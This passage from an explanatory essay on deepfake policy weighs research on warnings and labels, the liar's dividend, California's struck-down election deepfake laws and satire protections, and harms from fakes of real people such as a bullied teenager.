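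### What warnings cost genuine footage

Generic warnings seem to be the easiest safeguard to apply because nobody has to work out which videos are fake, but Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment shows a problem with them. Some participants watched a genuine recording of the confession, which was good evidence against Carter within the scenario. A few of these participants saw a specific warning that wrongly called the recording a deepfake.

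| Warning before the genuine recording | Carter is guilty | The video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| Generic | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Specific, and wrong | 1.29 | 0.97 |

The generic warning reduced ratings of guilt by 0.69 points (d = 0.60) without making people more suspicious of the recording. They were slightly less inclined to call it fake, though that difference could be due to chance. The warning removed 28 per cent of the genuine recording's effect, measured against the control group's average of −0.29.

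The same warning reduced ratings of guilt by 1.41 points among people who watched the deepfake, about twice the reduction among those who watched a genuine video. If a point of misplaced trust in a fake is as bad as a point of misplaced doubt about a real video, a generic warning does more harm than good once people see more than about two genuine videos of wrongdoing for every fake one. Each group had only about 40 people, and the difference between the two reductions may be due to chance, so the true ratio could be quite different. But genuine news footage surely outnumbers deepfakes by more than two to one in most people's viewing. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding generic warnings.

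Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow reached a similar conclusion in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In two survey experiments, telling people about deepfakes didn't make them better at spotting one, but it did make them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including real ones. The two papers differ on whether warnings make people suspect that a particular video is fake, but in both, genuine footage had less effect on viewers who had been warned.

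Labels on specific fakes can also have a side effect, because people may assume that unlabelled videos are real. Mitrevska and colleagues note that this effect has persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that it could make people trust the fakes that a platform misses, but they also cite contrary evidence from *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. That study also found that people doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them, because they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. The study tested text, but people might also doubt a real photograph labelled for a minor AI edit.

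The personal-use exemption makes the problem of unlabelled fakes worse in Europe. A private citizen needn't label a fake of the mayor, although a company must label even a harmless AI advertisement if it meets the definition of a deep fake. Viewers who learn to look for the official icon could wrongly conclude that anything without it is real.

Meta raised the opposite worry when it signed the code of practice, warning that a growing number of labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land. Meta has a commercial interest in fewer labels, but the concern is reasonable. Wittenberg and colleagues also expect labels to lose some of their effect as people see more of them.

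Finally, a guilty person can benefit by claiming that a real video is fake, which legal scholars call the liar's dividend. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, wrongly labelling the genuine confession as fake reduced its effect by 36 per cent. But that label seemed to come from a platform, and people may be less willing to believe the accused. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested such denials by politicians in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but the claims were largely ineffective when there was video of it. That is reassuring for now, but it depends on people thinking that video is hard to fake.

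For the same reason, a platform should hesitate to label a video fake when it isn't sure. Viewers can't check the label themselves if the video is polished and has no obvious flaw, such as a six-fingered hand.

### Satire and the California rulings

After Musk shared Kohls's parody of Harris, California passed two laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. One, AB 2839, let people sue over deceptive election content distributed knowingly and with malice. It defined such content as media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It allowed satire only with a notice in letters at least as large as the largest other text in the video. On Kohls's parody, the notice would have filled the screen.

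Kohls sued, and in October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That month he also struck down the other law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and didn't decide whether it also violated the First Amendment.

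In the 2024 ruling, Mendez reasoned that people can answer a misleading video with their own speech, which restricts expression less than a ban. The research on corrections only partly supports this reasoning. Fact-checks repaired most of the damage from fake scandal videos, but not the damage from forged speeches attributed to Pelosi and Buma. Replying seems to work well when the harm comes from a false belief, but less well when it comes from a feeling.

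Courts still shouldn't allow governments to ban satire because it affects people's feelings. In 1988, the US Supreme Court ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell, who had sued *Hustler* magazine over a mock advertisement in which he described having sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury had found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award because public figures have to put up with such attacks if people are to be free to criticise them. American law therefore protects obvious fakes of this kind even when they cause distress.

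The two sides of the policy dispute may disagree less than they seem to. Defenders of satire can accept Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that a label doesn't make a serious fake harmless. They object to rules that treat a forged confession and a joke alike, or that force satirists to cover their jokes with a warning. A law could require an easily noticeable label without requiring it to fill the screen, as the EU does for satire. Satirists who don't want even that can make the fiction more obvious, which the experiments on implausible stories suggest would also reduce the risk of false beliefs.

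### Real people and scenes that show nobody

Many of these difficulties don't arise when a video shows no real person. A video of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't damage anyone's reputation and needs no one's consent. It could only do harm by making people believe something false, and the evidence on absurd claims suggests this risk is tiny. There is no good case for refusing to generate it, removing it or limiting how often people see it.

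A believable scene can do harm without showing anyone recognisable. A fake video of a burst dam could make people flee their homes, and one of a missile strike could lead others to call for revenge. Rules that require people's consent to use their likeness would cover neither video. A platform has good reason to slow the dam video's spread while it checks, and a label should state plainly that the dam hasn't burst.

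Absurd fakes of real people are the hardest to judge, because they can hurt someone without deceiving anyone, and experiments haven't cleanly measured that harm. Who the person is matters a good deal. A president can respond to a fake video of himself on a whale from the most prominent office in the country, and the public has a strong interest in being able to mock him. If classmates make the same video of a 14-year-old girl because they think she is fat, she has neither his power to reply nor a public role that invites ridicule. Her classmates all know the video is fake, so a rule that covers only fakes that could pass for real would not help her. A generator that required her consent would not have made the video.
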